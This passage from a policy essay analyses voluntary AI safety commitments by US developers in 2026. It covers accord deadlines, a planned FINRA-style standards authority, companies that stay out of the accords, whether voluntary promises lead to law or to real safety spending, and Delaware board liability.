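- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timetable for its technical controls.
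- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same date, each will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

As of 6 December, the commitments remained voluntary and the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire an auditor on 31 December and not receive the first report until 2028.

Officials and companies at the meeting also repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries about cryptography did "not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The subject is narrow, but a council would need to produce this kind of joint statement about safety work so that each company knows what the others and the government believe.

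Officials and developers now meet to agree on dates, so the arrangement is fairly close to a joint body. It would become one if the meetings continued after the task force delivers its report.

### A standards authority without the government

Three of the signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have been planning a more ambitious body. The plan grew out of Demis Hassabis's July proposal for a testing body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' regulator. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with the other two.

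Hassabis had wanted the government to back the new body, and the companies first pursued a version with federal oversight. That version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The companies now plan to proceed without the government and hope to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. This account comes from unnamed sources who spoke to the news site The Information, and *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) repeats it without confirming it. The authority would reportedly set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has said what it could do to a company that broke its rules.

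FINRA's history suggests that this is the hardest part. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, began in 1939 under a 1938 law. Membership was voluntary, but members could not offer an outside firm better terms than the general public got, so a firm that stayed out lost the discounts that dealers gave one another. In 1983 Congress required brokers to join a self-regulatory body. Today FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and expulsion generally puts the firm out of business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules.

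The planned authority would have committees like FINRA's, but not the law that gives those committees their power. Its founders could hardly copy the old trading rule, since AI developers do not depend on discounts from one another, and competition regulators would object if the founders tried to exclude a rival. Customers might instead give developers a reason to join. If banks, hospitals or federal agencies bought only from developers with a certified auditor, a company that stayed out would lose sales.

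Meta opposes the plan. Zuckerberg's accord, which appeared within a week of The Information's report, lets each company pick its own auditor and write its own standards. This would better suit a company that did not want its rivals to set its tests, but whether Zuckerberg had that in mind is a guess. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, a smaller company, has a similar objection. He agrees that AI needs guardrails, but says in a blog post quoted by The Straits Times that the argument is about who writes them and whose interests they protect.

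The two schemes could still work together. The accord requires outside auditors but provides no way to judge their quality, and the authority would certify them. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic used only certified auditors, Meta would have to explain to its customers why it did not.

### Companies that stay out

On 9 November 2026 six countries and ten companies signed another agreement, the French-sponsored Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China did not sign. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord, while Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, and Google and Meta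 signed only the White House accord.

A company can choose whichever of the several accords requires the least of it and still say that it has signed one. The overlap also makes it harder for a developer to know what its rivals have promised. Neither of the two agreements covers all the leading American companies.

The absentees matter less if safety spending mostly protects the company that does it, since six careful developers are still better than none. They matter more if one company's disaster would harm everyone, because a developer may then see little point in spending heavily unless all the others do too. In the assurance game, a developer spends high if it thinks the chance of being matched is above two-thirds. If it needs all five other signatories to match it, and each decides independently, each must be about 92 per cent likely to spend high, because 0.92 multiplied by itself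 five times is about two-thirds. If it also needs Microsoft, Amazon and DeepSeek, which have made no promise, the figure for each company rises to about 95 per cent.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. The commitments covered safety teams, testing and research. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace noted at the time that they closely resembled those Western companies had made in Seoul. But similar commitments offer little reassurance if neither group can check what the other does. The American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 on a channel for handling AI incidents. A few days later, Trump said he had not wanted to do anything with China because the United States was ahead.

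The European Union deals with companies that stay out better than the White House accord does, because the AI Act applies to them anyway. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that rejects the code has to show in some other way that it meets the law, a requirement that American companies do not face if they reject the accord.

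### Coordination or delay

The dates agreed in December are the best recent evidence in favor of a council. In September, six fierce competitors signed a page of general promises. Nine weeks later, without any new law, they accepted a common timetable, and each now knows the other five have too. Semafor reported that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). On this reading, talking helped the companies cooperate by assuring each that the others would too, as it does in a stag hunt, and Zuckerberg was right to call the accord a start.

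Critics see such arrangements as a way to put off legislation. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserves so much faith. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Two Democratic members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer, have questioned whether the task force will lead to lasting or concrete safeguards. The history of online privacy partly supports these critics. Websites responded to a threat of legislation by posting thousands of privacy notices, and the law never passed.

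The earlier AI commitments do not settle whether voluntary accords lead to binding law. In 2023 the companies said their commitments would last until regulation covered the same issues. Three months later Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, though Trump revoked that order on returning to office. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which the companies had promised in Seoul to do. A law of that kind is easier to pass when the main companies already comply. The White House accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Congress, however, has passed no general law on frontier AI safety in the three years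 since the first commitments.

The accord would be difficult to blame for this. Trump promised never to stifle the technology and rejected calls for guardrails on the day he signed the accord, so he would probably have opposed a strict law even without it. To make their case, critics would need to find legislators who were ready to support a bill but dropped it because of the companies' promises. Lobbying on the FRONTIER Act in the new Congress could also provide evidence. It would support the critics if Meta or Google argued that the accord makes the bill unnecessary, and weaken their case if the companies asked Congress to write the four layers into law.

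Announcements from all six signatories that they have hired an auditor would not be enough to show that the accord worked. Anthropic and OpenAI had reasons to hire one anyway. Hiring by SpaceX, Meta and Nvidia would be stronger evidence, especially if their auditors got real access to unreleased models and published their findings. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, so they offer a rough comparison. If they appoint outside auditors and board committees at about the same time, the accord probably added little, although they might also be imitating the signatories. Comparing six companies with two cannot prove much, but CAST in aviation and INPO in nuclear power allowed no such comparison because nearly everyone in those industries joined.

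If a company has no auditor by the end of January and neither the task force nor its rivals react, those rivals will learn that the deadlines were optional.

Even full compliance would not show that discussion works without compulsion. The companies set their dates six months after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and a month after Democrats won both houses of Congress. The board committees are due to meet by 31 January, less than two weeks before the task force is expected to advise Trump on the government's role. According to MeriTalk, Scott Kupor has said that officials will not simply wait for companies to report that they have done their work, and he wants the government to be able to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. A developer could keep all its January promises mainly to influence the task force's February report. A better test would come later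 in 2027, after the report is out, when the companies have to decide whether to renew and tighten their commitments.

### Whether promises about procedure bring spending

The December commitments are all procedural, specifying whom a company must appoint and what documents it must have. A company could meet all of them while spending less on safety than it did the year before, and it could form its "internal team" by renaming an existing team.

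Big technology companies have shown that they will make voluntary promises about money. In March 2026, seven of them signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, agreeing to pay for the power generation and infrastructure their data centres need so that other consumers would not have to. That pledge has no legal force either, but a power station has a price, the utility knows who paid it, and voters notice when their electricity bills go up. Safety research has none of these advantages, which may partly explain why nobody at the White House lunch in September appears to have proposed a figure for it.

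Procedures themselves cost money, and accounting gives an idea of how much. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after Enron collapsed, required American public companies to assess their financial controls and have an outside auditor check them. Financial Executives International surveyed 217 companies in 2005 and found that complying cost them an average of $4.36 million in the first year, less than 0.1 per cent of their average revenue of about $5 billion. Auditing AI models is less established than auditing accounts and would cost more, but auditors' fees alone are unlikely to change a developer's safety budget much.

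The first layer of the accord, monitoring models during training and use, could matter far more. A developer that applied monitoring like OpenAI's to models accounting for a tenth of its computing would add about 2 per cent to its total computing bill. For Anthropic, 2 per cent of computing and infrastructure costs in the first half of 2026 would be about $180 million.

The procedural promises could lead to substantial spending if the minimum standards due in January require more monitoring than companies do now. But each company writes its own internal standards and can set them at a level it already meets. A shared minimum would be harder to weaken, and the companies have promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, though they gave no date.

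Board committees may turn out to be the most effective part of the accord because of general corporate law in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Shareholders there can sue directors who ignore clear warnings about a serious risk. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, a Delaware court allowed such a case to go ahead in 2021, partly because Boeing's board had no committee responsible for safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Once an outside auditor has told a committee in writing that the company's monitoring is inadequate, directors will find it risky to refuse the money to fix it. The voluntary accord would then lead to additional spending. This depends on the auditor being willing to write the warning, and companies that choose their own auditors can pick lenient ones.

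The same procedures could produce the spending figures that a council would need. An auditor already checking a company's controls could also check its safety spending, using a definition common to all six companies. The board committee could then publish the previous year's total. This would require no new institution or law, only an addition to the commitments, which the signatories have said they will keep meeting to improve.
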